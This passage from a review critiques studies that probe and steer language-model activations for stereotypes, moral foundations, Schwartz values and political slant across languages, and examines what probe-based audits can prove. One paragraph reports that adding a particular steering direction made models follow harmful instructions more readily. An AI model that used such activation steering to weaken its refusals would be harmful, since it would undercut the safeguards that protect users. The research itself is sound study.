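These peaks are averages over 24 combinations of category and language, which implies a separate probe for each combination. The results show that every language's activations carry the distinction, but not that it has the same direction in all of them, because the researchers did not apply a probe trained in one language to another.

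That test would be easy to run because the items are translations of each other. A researcher would train the probe on English items and test it on Turkish ones, keeping all translations of an item on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the probe might succeed only because its training data included the English version of the same story. Testing the age probe on disability items would also be useful. If it failed, we would have little reason to think that the model represents "stereotyped" as a general property.

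The label is also narrower than "stereotype". In these items, the evidence always contradicts the stereotype, so the stereotyped answer is always wrong. A probe that detected only whether an answer fits the story could score perfectly without any information about stereotypes. This is plausible because the probes in *Fair Fact-Checking* distinguished true claims from false ones in several languages. Shuffling the labels can't rule it out, just as it can't separate party from ideology in the congressional probe. A better control would use stories with the same structure but no stereotype, such as one about two colleagues of the same age. If the probe separated right from wrong answers equally well in those stories, it would be detecting errors.

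Tumurchuluun and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, an English-centred model. Its peak was only 0.606 on average, with 0.757 in English and 0.556 across the other three languages. This fits both explanations, because a model that can't follow a Turkish story won't represent well either the stereotype in it or whether an answer fits the story.

### Where the answer changes

To find the layers with the most influence on the answer, the researchers used attribution patching. It approximates activation patching, the method that Dumas and colleagues used when they copied activations from one translation prompt into another. Activation patching needs a new run for every layer, whereas attribution patching estimates the effects for all layers together:

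effect of a layer ≈ g · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

In one of the comparisons, a_clean is the layer's activation when the story includes the evidence about the grandson, and a_corrupted is its activation when the story leaves that evidence out. Each entry in the gradient g corresponds to one number in the activation and measures how fast the correct answer's lead over the strongest alternative would grow if that number rose slightly. If a number is 2 higher in the clean run and its gradient is 0.1, it adds 0.2 to the estimate. The method assumes the effect is proportional to the change in activation, so the estimate can be wrong when the two activations are far apart.

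In all three models, the estimated influence peaked at the last layer. The probes had peaked much earlier, by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

This gap is probably less informative than it looks. A model computes the scores for its next word directly from the last layer's vector, so almost any difference between two prompts that changes the answer has to show up there. Questions about cooking would probably produce a late peak too. The middle layers also have some influence, which became detectable at layer 11 in Llama, before the probes peaked at layer 15, and at layer 17 in the other two models. A comparison with neutral questions would show whether any of this pattern is specific to stereotypes.

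### Removing one feature at a time

The last part of the study comes closest to testing whether languages share a mechanism. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many features. Ideally, few features are active at once and each stands for something recognisable. Tumurchuluun and colleagues searched four ready-made sets of autoencoders for features that responded differently to the stereotyped answer ("grandfather") and the alternative ("grandson").

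In one set, Llama-Scope, 139 of the selected features had published descriptions, and 123 of those descriptions matched the social category under study. The gender features included pronouns, words for men and women, and family roles. The disability features included autism, psychosis, depression and chronic illness. Most of these describe groups rather than links between groups and attributes. The selection method makes this likely, because a feature for old age will separate "grandfather" from "grandson" whether or not the model associates age with trouble using phones.

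The researchers then ablated, or removed, features one at a time. They converted an activation into features, set one to zero, converted the result back and let the model continue. They measured the change in bias on sentences from *SHADES*, a data set of stereotypes from 20 regions in 16 languages (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025). *SHADES* doesn't include Turkish, so this part of the study covers only English, Spanish and Dutch.

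Removing a feature could raise or lower the measured bias. For disability, removing Llama-Scope features shifted the bias towards the stereotype by 0.280 on average, while removing Gemma-Scope features shifted it away by 0.090. Removing features from the two multilingual sets had an average effect of about zero.

#### The language specificity score

To judge whether a feature has a similar effect in every language, the researchers divided the spread of its effects by their average size:

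language specificity score = standard deviation of the effects / average absolute effect

Suppose that removing a feature changes the bias by −0.10 in English, −0.08 in Spanish and −0.06 in Dutch. The average size is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.016, so the score, which is the standard deviation divided by the average size, is 0.20. If the changes are −0.10, −0.04 and −0.01, the score is 0.75. A feature with a score below 0.5 counts as language-agnostic.

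| Set of autoencoders | Training text | Features tested | Language-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | English | 535 | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope | English | 744 | 6% |
| Qwen-Multi | Multilingual | 702 | 6% |
| Llama-Multi | Multilingual | 499 | 7% |

The paper doesn't justify the threshold of 0.5, although the percentages depend on it and some features will pass by luck. Suppose a feature's effects in the three languages are completely unrelated, like three independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero. The probability that its score falls below a threshold t is then

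1 − 1 / √(1 + t²)

If features' effects in different languages were unrelated, 4% of features would count as language-agnostic at a threshold of 0.3, 11% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. At the researchers' threshold of 0.5, three of the four sets fall below this chance level. Only Llama-Scope, at 18%, offers some evidence of effects shared between languages. If the standard deviation divides by n − 1 instead of n, the chance level falls to about 7%, and the same three sets are still not above it.

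The study also reports that no feature had similar effects across social categories, and concludes that effects are more stable across languages than across categories. Part of this contrast arises because the study compares six categories but only three languages, and effects are less likely to be similar across more groups. With six categories, fewer than 1% of features with unrelated effects would pass the similarity test. A fairer baseline would shuffle each language's effects among the features, recompute the scores and count how many features pass.

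### The same stereotype at different strengths

The bias score itself is another reason for caution about the ablation results. A common way to score a stereotype is to compare the probability of a sentence about one group with that of the same sentence about another. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Missing Minimal Pair* how this can go wrong. They computed how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to continue "Boys" and "Girls" with each of two phrases. The figures are average log-probabilities per token, so values closer to zero mean a more likely continuation.

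| | "good at math" | "bad at math" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |

Judged by the first column alone, the model associates girls with being good at maths. By the second column alone, it associates them with being bad at maths. Both phrases are simply likelier after "Girls". Subtracting one difference from the other removes this general preference:

(−3.15 + 2.82) − (−3.26 + 2.78) = +0.15

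The result is a weak link between boys and being good at maths. Depending on the model and language, 17% to 30% of the *SHADES* stereotypes that Stepanova and colleagues tested gave contradictory results like this when scored with a single pair. Tumurchuluun and colleagues measured their ablation effects with the data set's own score, which is also a single-pair score. Some of the changes they recorded may therefore be in how likely a group's name makes any continuation, rather than in a stereotype.

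Stepanova and colleagues compared languages using a version of their measure based on mutual information. It is 0 if the group gives no information about which of the two attributes will follow, and 1 if the group fully determines the attribute. The maths example scores only about 0.001. They applied the measure to nine models and 98 stereotypes available in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, with several paraphrases of each.

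Language explained 6.12% of the variation in stereotype strength, the choice of model 4.37%, and the type of stereotype 10.39%. The interaction between language and stereotype type explained a further 6.21%. In many models, stereotypes about people from particular regions were weaker in Russian, Spanish and Chinese than in English. Gender stereotypes hardly differed between languages.

The group and the attribute stay the same in translation, so this is fairly direct evidence that the strength of a link can depend on the language. Tokenization could explain part of the effect. The measure divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, so links may appear weaker in a language that needs more tokens for the same phrase. But that should weaken gender stereotypes as well. The scores are also noisy. When the researchers ranked the stereotypes separately with each half of the paraphrases,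 the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.68 in English and 0.56 in Chinese.

### Which stereotypes appear in which language

A fixed list of translated sentences can reveal differences in strength, but not stereotypes missing from the list. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, avoided this limit by having 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Three language models then extracted the character's other traits from the story. If poor characters were disabled significantly more often than others, for example, the researchers recorded an association between poverty and disability. They asked 247 people in Britain to rate the associations for harm.

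About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Other harmful associations appeared in all ten languages, such as those linking poverty with disability and administrative support jobs with women. The stereotypes overlapped most in French, Italian and Dutch. Dutch is Germanic and the other two are Romance languages, so the overlap doesn't follow language families.

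Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models adopt the cultural frame of the prompt language instead of transferring one set of stereotypes to all languages. The evidence that stereotypes are local is good, but it probably overstates how local they are. For example, an association that narrowly misses statistical significance in Dutch counts as absent there, even if the Dutch stories show the same tendency.

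The researchers also predicted that prompting in a language would produce more harmful associations about groups that are minorities among its speakers. Their appendix lists 26 tests of this prediction that had enough data to analyse. Seven showed a significant increase, four a significant decrease and 15 no significant difference. For instance, French prompts produced more harmful associations about Jewish people but not about Muslims.

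#### The same word for different people

The language of the prompt also changed where the stories' characters came from. Among characters with an identifiable origin, 84% were South Asian in the Hindi stories and 80% were Latin American in the Portuguese ones. In the English stories, 37% were Latin American and 33% were North American.

This may explain an unexpected result about Christians. The models produced more harmful associations about them in the seven languages whose speakers are mostly Christian than in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models associate "Christian" with a different population in each language, such as working-class Latin American immigrants in English, and with the stereotypes about that population. If they are right, the category is less shared than it seems, because the same label refers to different people. A probe for "Christian"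 could transfer perfectly from English to Hindi without revealing this difference.

A researcher could separate the two by stating the character's country in every prompt and changing only the language. If Hindi and English stories about Brazilian Christians contained the same stereotypes, the original difference would have come from the choice of characters. If they still differed, the links would depend on the language.

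#### Two countries, one language

Language is an imperfect stand-in for society. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) collected Reddit posts from communities linked to different countries that share a language. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, chose ten times between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped version of each post. The score measures how lopsided the choices were, from 0 for an even split to 1 for the same choice every time.

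| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Canada | 0.220 |
| Australia | 0.279 |
| Spain | 0.301 |
| Mexico | 0.329 |

All six models had higher scores for Australia than for Canada, and for Mexico than for Spain. However, the score doesn't show which version a model preferred. Ten coin tosses would also give an average score of 0.246, and the posts differed in topic and wording. The results suggest that a single Spanish or English score can hide differences between countries, but they don't show that the models hold different stereotypes about Mexicans and Spaniards.

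Better labels would come from people who know the society in question. *StereoTales* acknowledges that its British raters may have missed associations that are offensive mainly in India or Ukraine. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024) contains more than 25,000 human-annotated stereotypes for 23 pairs of language and region, and *SHADES* also has annotations by region. With such labels, a researcher could test transfer to another society without changing the language, by training a probe on stereotypes recognised in the United States and testing it on stereotypes recognised only in India, all in English.

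A model could have both local stereotypes and some that spread from one language to others. *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2025) calls this spread "stereotype leakage". Having both kinds would fit the mixture of local and shared associations in *StereoTales*.

### Grammar and names as shortcuts

Probes for gender stereotypes have a more basic problem, because languages differ in how many words they mark for gender. In French, "elle est arrivée" ("she arrived") marks the subject as female twice, in the pronoun and in the last letter of the verb. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". A probe trained on French may therefore do well by detecting gendered word endings, which Turkish doesn't have.

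Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, measured how much such cues contribute. They had 12 models write stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. They trained a probe to predict whether the main character was female or male, then repeated the test after deleting the character's name and a list of direct gender terms. The table gives the probe's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

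| | Full text | Names and gender terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.999 | 0.634 |
| English news | 1.000 | 0.771 |
| Chinese stories | 0.994 | 0.674 |
| Chinese news | 0.988 | 0.646 |
| French stories | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| French news | 0.997 | 0.960 |

The deletion removed most of the information about the character's gender in English and Chinese but almost none in French, where grammatical agreement still revealed it. Without this check, a researcher might conclude that all three languages represent gender equally well, or that French stories differ more in how they portray men and women.

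This probe uses embeddings from E5-large, a model separate from the 12 that wrote the texts. Each embedding is a vector that summarises a finished text. The results therefore show what cues the texts contain, not how the 12 models represent gender. But a probe on a model's own activations could use the same cues whenever the text contains them.

Names can also be mistaken for cultural knowledge. Feng and colleagues extracted cultural references, such as places, dishes and festivals, from the texts and trained a probe to identify the language each came from. The probe scored 0.991 on the original wording, 0.721 after translation into English and 0.558 after they also masked the names, where chance was 0.333. Much of the apparent cultural difference therefore came from wording and names.

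The measured level of stereotyping also depends on the task. English answers followed stereotypes more strongly when the models picked a gendered word for an occupation than in stories, and English news reports showed almost no stereotyping on average. Chinese scores varied much less between tasks. A study using only news reports would therefore rank Chinese as clearly more stereotyped than English, but one using only the word-choice task would not. Some news reports gave no clear gender for the main character, which also pulls their score towards zero.

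Sun's test keeps grammar from determining the model's choice. If a Spanish sentence begins "Ella es" ("she is"), only the feminine "ingeniera" ("engineer") fits, so the model's choice isn't evidence about stereotypes. Sun instead left both the pronoun and the occupation blank and offered two grammatical pairs, "él" with "ingeniero" and "ella" with "ingeniera".

A similar precaution for a probe is to record the activation before any word reveals the person's gender. In English, "The dentist said that" doesn't reveal it. In Spanish, the article in "el dentista" or "la dentista" does, but "mi dentista" ("my dentist") doesn't. Using "mi" works only for occupations whose names are the same for men and women. The Spanish words for "engineer" and "nurse", which are among the occupations with the strongest gender stereotypes, have separate masculine and feminine forms.

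## Moral concepts and social values

Building a probe for moral concepts requires a list of them, and psychologists don't agree on one. Most labels come from two theories, moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory of basic values. A probe can detect only the categories on its list, so it matters how psychologists developed each list and whom they tested it on.

### Two lists

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists in the United States developed moral foundations theory in the 2000s. It sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). Psychologists call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. Haidt had done fieldwork in Brazil and India, but the early questionnaire data came mainly from visitors to an English-language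 website, most of them American. In those data, conservatives gave more weight to the binding foundations than liberals did.

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz tested his theory of values internationally from the start, and his main paper, published in 1992, reports results from 20 countries. The theory has ten values, such as security, achievement, tradition and benevolence, which are broad goals in life rather than judgements of right and wrong. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, benevolence is next to universalism and opposite achievement. These values explained left–right self-placement in Western Europe but not in post-communist countries, and the scale used to measure them reaches only metric equivalence across countries.

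### When fairness became two foundations

Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the moral foundations questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), using data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They found that the old fairness category combined two distinct concerns, equality (treating people alike and giving them similar shares) and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). Two employees may both appeal to fairness when one wants a bonus split evenly and the other wants it to go to whoever worked hardest. In the United States, equality appeals more to the left and proportionality more to the right.

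A direction trained on the old category mixes the two. Suppose a researcher computes it as the average activation on fairness texts minus the average on some contrasting texts, and a share s of the fairness texts concern equality while the rest concern proportionality. Then

θ(fairness) = s θ(equality) + (1 − s) θ(proportionality)

where each θ is a difference from the same contrasting texts. The label "fairness" doesn't record s, which can vary a good deal between data sets. The standard fairness vignettes in psychology mostly describe cheating and free riding, which are closer to proportionality. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, illustrates the same category with a post that demands equal access to healthcare regardless of income, which is clearly about equality. If a probe trained on the vignettes does badly on such posts, the reason may be that the label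 covers different things in the two sources.

### Moral directions in 14 models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five foundations in seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested two versions of each model, one trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions. They started with the standard vignettes, each a one-sentence scene in which someone does something wrong, and used gpt-5-mini to expand the set to about 200 per foundation, which human experts then reviewed. They included a sixth category, breaches of social convention that aren't immoral, as a control. For each foundation and layer, the direction was the average activation on that foundation's scenes minus the average on scenes from the other categories.

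Yu and colleagues checked the directions on ordinary language by applying them to Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. They measured the distance between the scores of morally labelled texts and those of the social-convention baseline, in units of the spread within each group. In the versions trained only to predict text, every foundation was separable from the baseline in every model, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority tended to be the easiest to separate and loyalty the hardest.

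Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges from predicting text alone. The separation is real but modest. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.71 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69 and a distance of 0.16 to about 0.55, compared with 0.945 for the party probe on congressional tweets. The moral figures also come from the best layer for each foundation, chosen from the layers where the direction pointed the right way. In the text-prediction version of Llama-3.1-8B, it pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers on average, which further training reduced to 4%.

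The researchers also treat the separate directions as evidence that morality has several independent parts, against a rival theory that reduces all moral judgement to perceived harm. This inference is weaker because the method computes one direction for each label, so five labels will always yield five directions. These would probably be separable even if the labels were topics such as school, sport and medicine. The fairness direction, for example, was separable in every model, although the revised questionnaire treats fairness as two foundations.

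#### Steering moral answers

Yu and colleagues then added each direction to the activations while the models answered the revised questionnaire. The answers moved steadily with the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, measured at the layer that responded best.

They averaged the equality and proportionality questions back into one fairness score. Very different effects can produce the same average, as in this hypothetical example.

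| Change in equality | Change in proportionality | Reported change in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

In the last row, steering towards "fairness" has made the model's answers less egalitarian. Reporting the two scores separately would show which row is closest to the truth and would need no new experiments.

Yu and colleagues also tested the directions on a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and a single question about political views, with answers from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Steering shifted answers to both in the ways psychological theory predicts, including the link between binding foundations and conservatism.

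This is good evidence that the models connect morality with politics, but they reproduce a pattern that psychologists established largely with American respondents. That pattern may not hold in post-communist Europe, for example. If steering towards authority moved the model just as far to the right when it answered as a Slovak voter, the model would probably be applying the American pattern to Slovakia.

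The study's materials are in English. It compares models from Western and Chinese developers, but asking a Chinese company's model questions in English doesn't test another language or the moral views of people in China.

### English value directions in four other languages

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether English directions for Schwartz's ten values work in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. They had a model answer 26,334 questions from real chatbot users under two conditions, first without special instructions and then with a prompt to prioritise a value, such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed the value. For each condition, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on answers that didn't express the value from the average on answers that did. They call the direction from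 the first condition "intrinsic" and the one from the second "prompted".

The researchers also looked for individual neurons that contribute to these directions. Each neuron sets the weight of one fixed vector in a layer's feed-forward network. They selected neurons whose vectors had a large component in the plane containing the intrinsic and prompted directions. They called a neuron "shared" if its vector's projection onto that plane pointed within 30 degrees of the axis the two directions have in common. They steered with these neurons by multiplying the neurons' activity by a constant.

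The outcome measure was the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they resemble people described as having various goals. The table shows how much steering raised the score for the intended value on a six-point scale, averaged over the ten values. All the directions and neurons came from English.

| | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
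| Qwen2.5-7B, intrinsic direction | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted direction | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared neurons | +1.28 | +0.91 | +1.85 | +1.65 | +1.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shared neurons | +1.07 | +0.97 | +0.83 | +0.58 | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shared neurons | +0.34 | −0.31 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −1.59 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the English directions work in all five languages, and better in Spanish than in English. This may be because the model starts with lower scores in Spanish, which would leave more room for improvement. Han and colleagues found that steering had less effect when a model already scored highly on a value, with correlations of −0.66 for intrinsic and −0.74 for prompted directions. The larger gain in Spanish therefore doesn't show that Spanish values lie closer to the English direction than English ones do. Studies that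 compare gains between languages should report the starting scores too.

Amplifying English value neurons in the smallest model lowered its scores in every other language, but the questionnaire format may explain this apparent opposite of transfer. When Han and colleagues steered the same model with the intrinsic direction, its Korean questionnaire score fell by 1.61. When the steered model answered the same questions in its own words and GPT-4o rated how strongly the answers expressed the value, the score rose by 0.20 on a ten-point scale. Steering may therefore have disrupted the model's use of the answer scale without reversing the values it expressed.

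The effect of steering also depends on its strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, a moderate push along the intrinsic direction raised the Chinese questionnaire score by 1.20, but a push twice as strong lowered it by 0.29. In English, the stronger push raised the score by 1.54. A researcher who chose the stronger push from the English results and tested only that setting in Chinese would wrongly conclude that the direction doesn't transfer.

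#### Values or obedience?

Besides values, the prompted direction seems to include a general tendency to do what the prompt says. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values, and the ten differences resembled each other, with an average cosine of 0.476. Adding the average difference to the activations made the models follow instructions more readily, including harmful instructions unrelated to the ten values.

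This tendency may account for part of the transfer. When the researchers removed the component along the intrinsic direction from the prompted one, the prompted direction's effect in English fell from +2.44 to +1.31. In Korean it hardly changed, going from +1.95 to +1.96. The Korean effect may therefore have come mostly from the part specific to being told what to value. That part still partly concerns the value itself, since it raises the probability of words such as "achieve" and "excellence", so obedience isn't the whole explanation. The intrinsic direction also transferred, which is better evidence that the languages share something about values.

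Han and colleagues also argue that their directions capture values by comparing them with Schwartz's circle. For each value, they took the axis shared by the intrinsic and prompted directions, then plotted the ten axes on a two-dimensional map. The map retained 72.5% of the variation and grouped the values much as Schwartz's circle does, which arbitrary directions would be unlikely to do. But GPT-4o-mini had sorted the answers using Schwartz's definitions, and an answer that fits "benevolence" will often fit "universalism" too, so some of the circle may come from overlapping labels. The map also couldn't reveal an eleventh value, because the researchers looked for only ten.

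### Starting from Chinese

Nearly all experiments on transfer take directions from English and test them elsewhere. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, starting with twelve Chinese Social Values at three levels: national (prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony), societal (freedom, equality, justice, rule of law) and personal (patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendliness).

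Xu and colleagues describe the list as rooted in Chinese culture. Its twelve items are the core socialist values, which the Chinese Communist Party has promoted since 2012, so they are better evidence of what the Chinese state endorses than of how Chinese people make moral judgements.

The researchers took topics from reports in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and had the DeepSeek-V3.2 model write dilemmas in Chinese. Each dilemma has one option that upholds a value and one that gives it up for a competing aim. Two annotators reviewed 19,200 dilemmas, and the researchers kept the 14,400 that both approved. They then produced versions in English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, which students of those languages checked.

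The content of a label such as "freedom" can differ greatly from what an American might expect. In one dilemma, a county governor has to decide whether to build tourist resorts that could damage the landscape. The option labeled pro-freedom is to build them, because this upholds the local government's freedom to choose its own path of development. Mistral-7B rated this option 0 out of 4 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Xu and colleagues picked the example to illustrate divergence, so it isn't typical. But Mistral's average support for the twelve values also varied widely, from 63.6 out of 100 in Chinese to 91.4 in Russian.

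For each value, Xu and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on the competing options from the average on the value-aligned ones. They added this direction to the activations in the half of the layers where the two averages were furthest apart. They then applied directions from the Chinese dilemmas to test sets in five other languages, including French and Vietnamese translations of the 2,400 test dilemmas made for this experiment. Average support for the values rose in all five languages. They show the gains only in a chart and interpret them as a sign that the languages partly share representations of values.

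The result weakens one explanation of earlier findings, that directions transfer only when they come from English. It doesn't show whether the shared representation is neutral or centred on English. If a model converts Chinese text into an English-centred space, a direction computed from Chinese text will also be in that space and will work in other languages for the same reason an English one does.

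#### What the Chinese directions contain

The directions may not be specific to the twelve values. The competing options stand for things like abuse of power, laziness in governance, hedonism and extreme individualism. Most people anywhere would disapprove of these, so the twelve directions could share a large component that separates decent from selfish conduct. Steering with them also made a model's answers more harmless on a separate Chinese safety test, as a general push towards good behaviour would. One test would be to steer with the patriotism direction and see whether support for friendliness rises as much as support for patriotism.

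A direction could also score well simply by making the model give higher ratings to everything, because the model rates only the value-aligned option, from "not at all like my choice" to "very like my choice". Asking the model to rate the competing option as well would test for this, because a genuine value direction should lower that rating.

The data set also draws partly on Western psychology, despite its Chinese starting point. Xu and colleagues used Schwartz's theory to identify what conflicts with each value, and added some conflicts specific to China. The dilemmas are Chinese in language and setting, but the contrasts that define the directions partly follow Schwartz's circular model of values.

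### Moral labels after translation

Almost all text with moral labels is in English, and labelling thousands of posts in another language is expensive. Skórski therefore used Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 labelled posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish, for around $200, and tested whether the translations preserved the moral content.

The first test used LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from many languages as vectors in one space. The English posts and their Polish translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. A second measure, which compares the pattern of similarities among the English posts with that among the Polish ones, was 0.860. It was lowest for a set of tweets from research on hate speech, which contain a lot of slang and African American English.

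In the second test, Skórski trained linear classifiers to predict the moral labels from the LaBSE vectors in English and in Polish. In most cases, the AUC differed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between the two languages. Claude Sonnet also rated samples of the translations, finding no problems in 94.6% of them and giving an average score of 8.9 out of 10. These ratings are weaker evidence than the classifier results because the translations came from the same family of models.

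The classifiers show only that moral concepts can be decoded in each language. Some of the agreement between languages comes from LaBSE itself, which is designed to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. The results don't show how a chatbot represents the same posts, though that would be easy to study with the Polish data set.

This is still encouraging for anyone who wants to train a moral probe in Polish. But the labels came from people who read the English originals, so the classifiers predict, from a Polish text, how those annotators judged the English version. Many of the posts are also American arguments translated into Polish, on subjects such as Black Lives Matter and US elections.

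### What translation keeps fixed

All three cross-lingual studies use translated tests. Han and colleagues translated a questionnaire, Xu and colleagues dilemmas, and Skórski posts. Translation is the right design for testing transfer to another language because it keeps the moral content the same. If a probe's reading changes between a post and its translation, the cause must be the language or the translation. But because the moral content stays the same, translated items provide little evidence about transfer to another society.

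Suppose a probe reproduces the American label for every post in both English and Polish, and so gets a perfect score in both languages. If Polish annotators would have labelled one post in five differently, the probe would be right only 80% of the time by their standards. No analysis of the translated data could reveal this, because the data contain no Polish judgements. Having Poles who hadn't seen the original labels relabel a few hundred posts would be enough for a first estimate of the disagreement.

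New annotators would still have to choose from the same list of categories. If the list lacks something that matters in their society, they can only leave a post unlabelled or put it under the nearest category. Xu and colleagues found such a gap when they matched their twelve values to those in Schwartz's scheme. Four had a direct equivalent and seven corresponded to a wider region of the scheme. Prosperity, which includes a nation's economic and military strength, had no counterpart.

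### Filial duty as a hard case

Filial duty, the obligation to honour and care for one's parents, is central to Confucian ethics. In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to Confucius and his followers, the Duke of She praises a man in his country for testifying against his own father, who had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that in his own country fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness lies in this.

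Moral foundations theory has no category for a son's duty to keep quiet about his father's theft. A probe for loyalty would probably respond to the son's silence, and a probe for fairness might register a violation. But both could give the same readings for a gang member who keeps quiet about an accomplice. Confucius regards the son's silence as upright, a judgment that doesn't extend to the gang member's. If the probes can't distinguish the two cases, they haven't captured the son's duty.

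Schwartz's questionnaire lists honouring parents and elders under conformity, which he defines as restraining impulses that might upset others or break social norms. That definition fits obedience better than years of looking after an elderly parent. The twelve Chinese Social Values don't include filial duty. Nepotism appears among the aims that conflict with equality and justice, so a justice direction built from those dilemmas might classify the son's silence as a moral failure.

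If a researcher translated the story of the sheep into six languages and the probe gave the same reading in each, transfer would be perfect by the usual standard, even though the probe had misclassified the story in the same way every time. Not all Chinese readers would side with Confucius, and the duke didn't either, but a probe can describe their disagreement only if it has a category for what they disagree about.

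Whether a model represents filial duty separately is a question that researchers could test within Chinese alone. They would ask Chinese writers for pairs of stories in which someone fulfils or neglects a duty to a parent, and compute a direction from the difference in average activations. They would then check how much of it the existing moral directions already cover. If those directions are at right angles to each other, the share they cover is

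share = cos² φ₁ + cos² φ₂ + … + cos² φₖ

where φ₁ to φₖ are the angles between the filial direction and each of the k existing ones. With cosines of 0.5 for loyalty, 0.4 for authority, −0.3 for fairness and zero for the rest, the share is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.5. Half of the filial direction would then lie outside the five foundations.

The leftover half could be noise from a small sample, or a difference in subject matter, such as more mentions of hospitals in the stories about dutiful children. The researchers would therefore have to test the leftover half on new stories about other situations, including some like the sheep story, in which duty to a parent conflicts with honesty. If it still separated dutiful from undutiful children, the model would represent something about filial duty that probes for the five foundations can't detect.

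## What a probe trained on US categories can prove in an audit

A probe trained on Congress can miss a conflict over caste or Catalan independence, just as a probe for the five moral foundations can miss filial duty. Such a gap can make an audit's verdict wrong, because the auditor wants to conclude from a neutral probe reading that the model is politically neutral for its users in country X.

### From a reading to a verdict

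That claim needs four premises:

1. The model's activations carry the concept in the users' language, in a form that the probe can read.
2. A higher reading means further right in country X, and zero marks the political centre there.
3. The conflicts that divide people in country X lie along the probe's axis.
4. The reading determines the slant of what the model writes.

To support the first premise, an auditor has to show that the probe separates texts that local people recognise as left-wing from those they recognise as right-wing. Without this check, the result from a probe that doesn't work in a language can look like neutrality. If left and right differ in that language along a direction at right angles to the probe's, both kinds of text get the same average score, and centring sets that average to zero, so every model would pass.

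The second premise makes claims about both the probe's direction and its zero point. An auditor can test the direction by checking whether the probe ranks local parties as local experts do. Moving the zero point doesn't change the ranking, so the zero point needs separate evidence, such as a party or text that the experts place at the centre. Evidence for the third premise comes from sources outside the model, such as surveys, votes and manifestos that show which issues divide the country.

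The fourth premise is the hardest to support. Roughly,

slant of the answers = b × reading + c × other influences

Steering changes the reading, so it can show that b isn't zero. A neutral reading removes the first term but leaves the second, which might include a direction the probe doesn't read or a tendency to cite sources from one side. The auditor has to examine the answers to show that the second term is small. A probe is therefore more useful for detecting a possible slant than for ruling one out.

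It may also be unclear whose politics the probe detects. When a user asks a hostile question about immigrants, the activations could reflect the slant of the question as well as that of the answer. The congressional probe was trained on prompts in which the model was about to speak as a named politician, so its accuracy there doesn't show whose slant it would detect when a user asks such a question.

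### False all-clears and false alarms

A false all-clear happens when a model takes sides in a conflict that the probe can't detect. If a model has a slant of size s along a direction at angle φ to the probe's, the reading is

reading = s × cos φ

At 80 degrees, a slant of 1 produces a reading of 0.17. An auditor who treats anything between −0.2 and +0.2 as neutral would pass the model.

Averaging a probe's readings across issues can also make a partisan model look neutral. If left-wing readings on welfare cancel out right-wing ones on abortion, the auditor will certify the model as neutral even though it sounds like Poland's Law and Justice party.

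A false alarm happens when an audit scores an ordinary local position as extreme. Suppose the Spanish centre lies at −0.3 on the American scale, partly because the main parties of left and right both accept public health care. An audit that treats zero as the centre would fail a model at −0.3, although the model is in the middle of Spanish politics. If the developer then steered the model to zero, it would pass, but this would be a false all-clear because Spanish users would get a model 0.3 to the right of their centre.

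### What developers measure

The two most detailed evaluations that developers have published don't mention probes. Both grade what a model writes, and both start from American politics.

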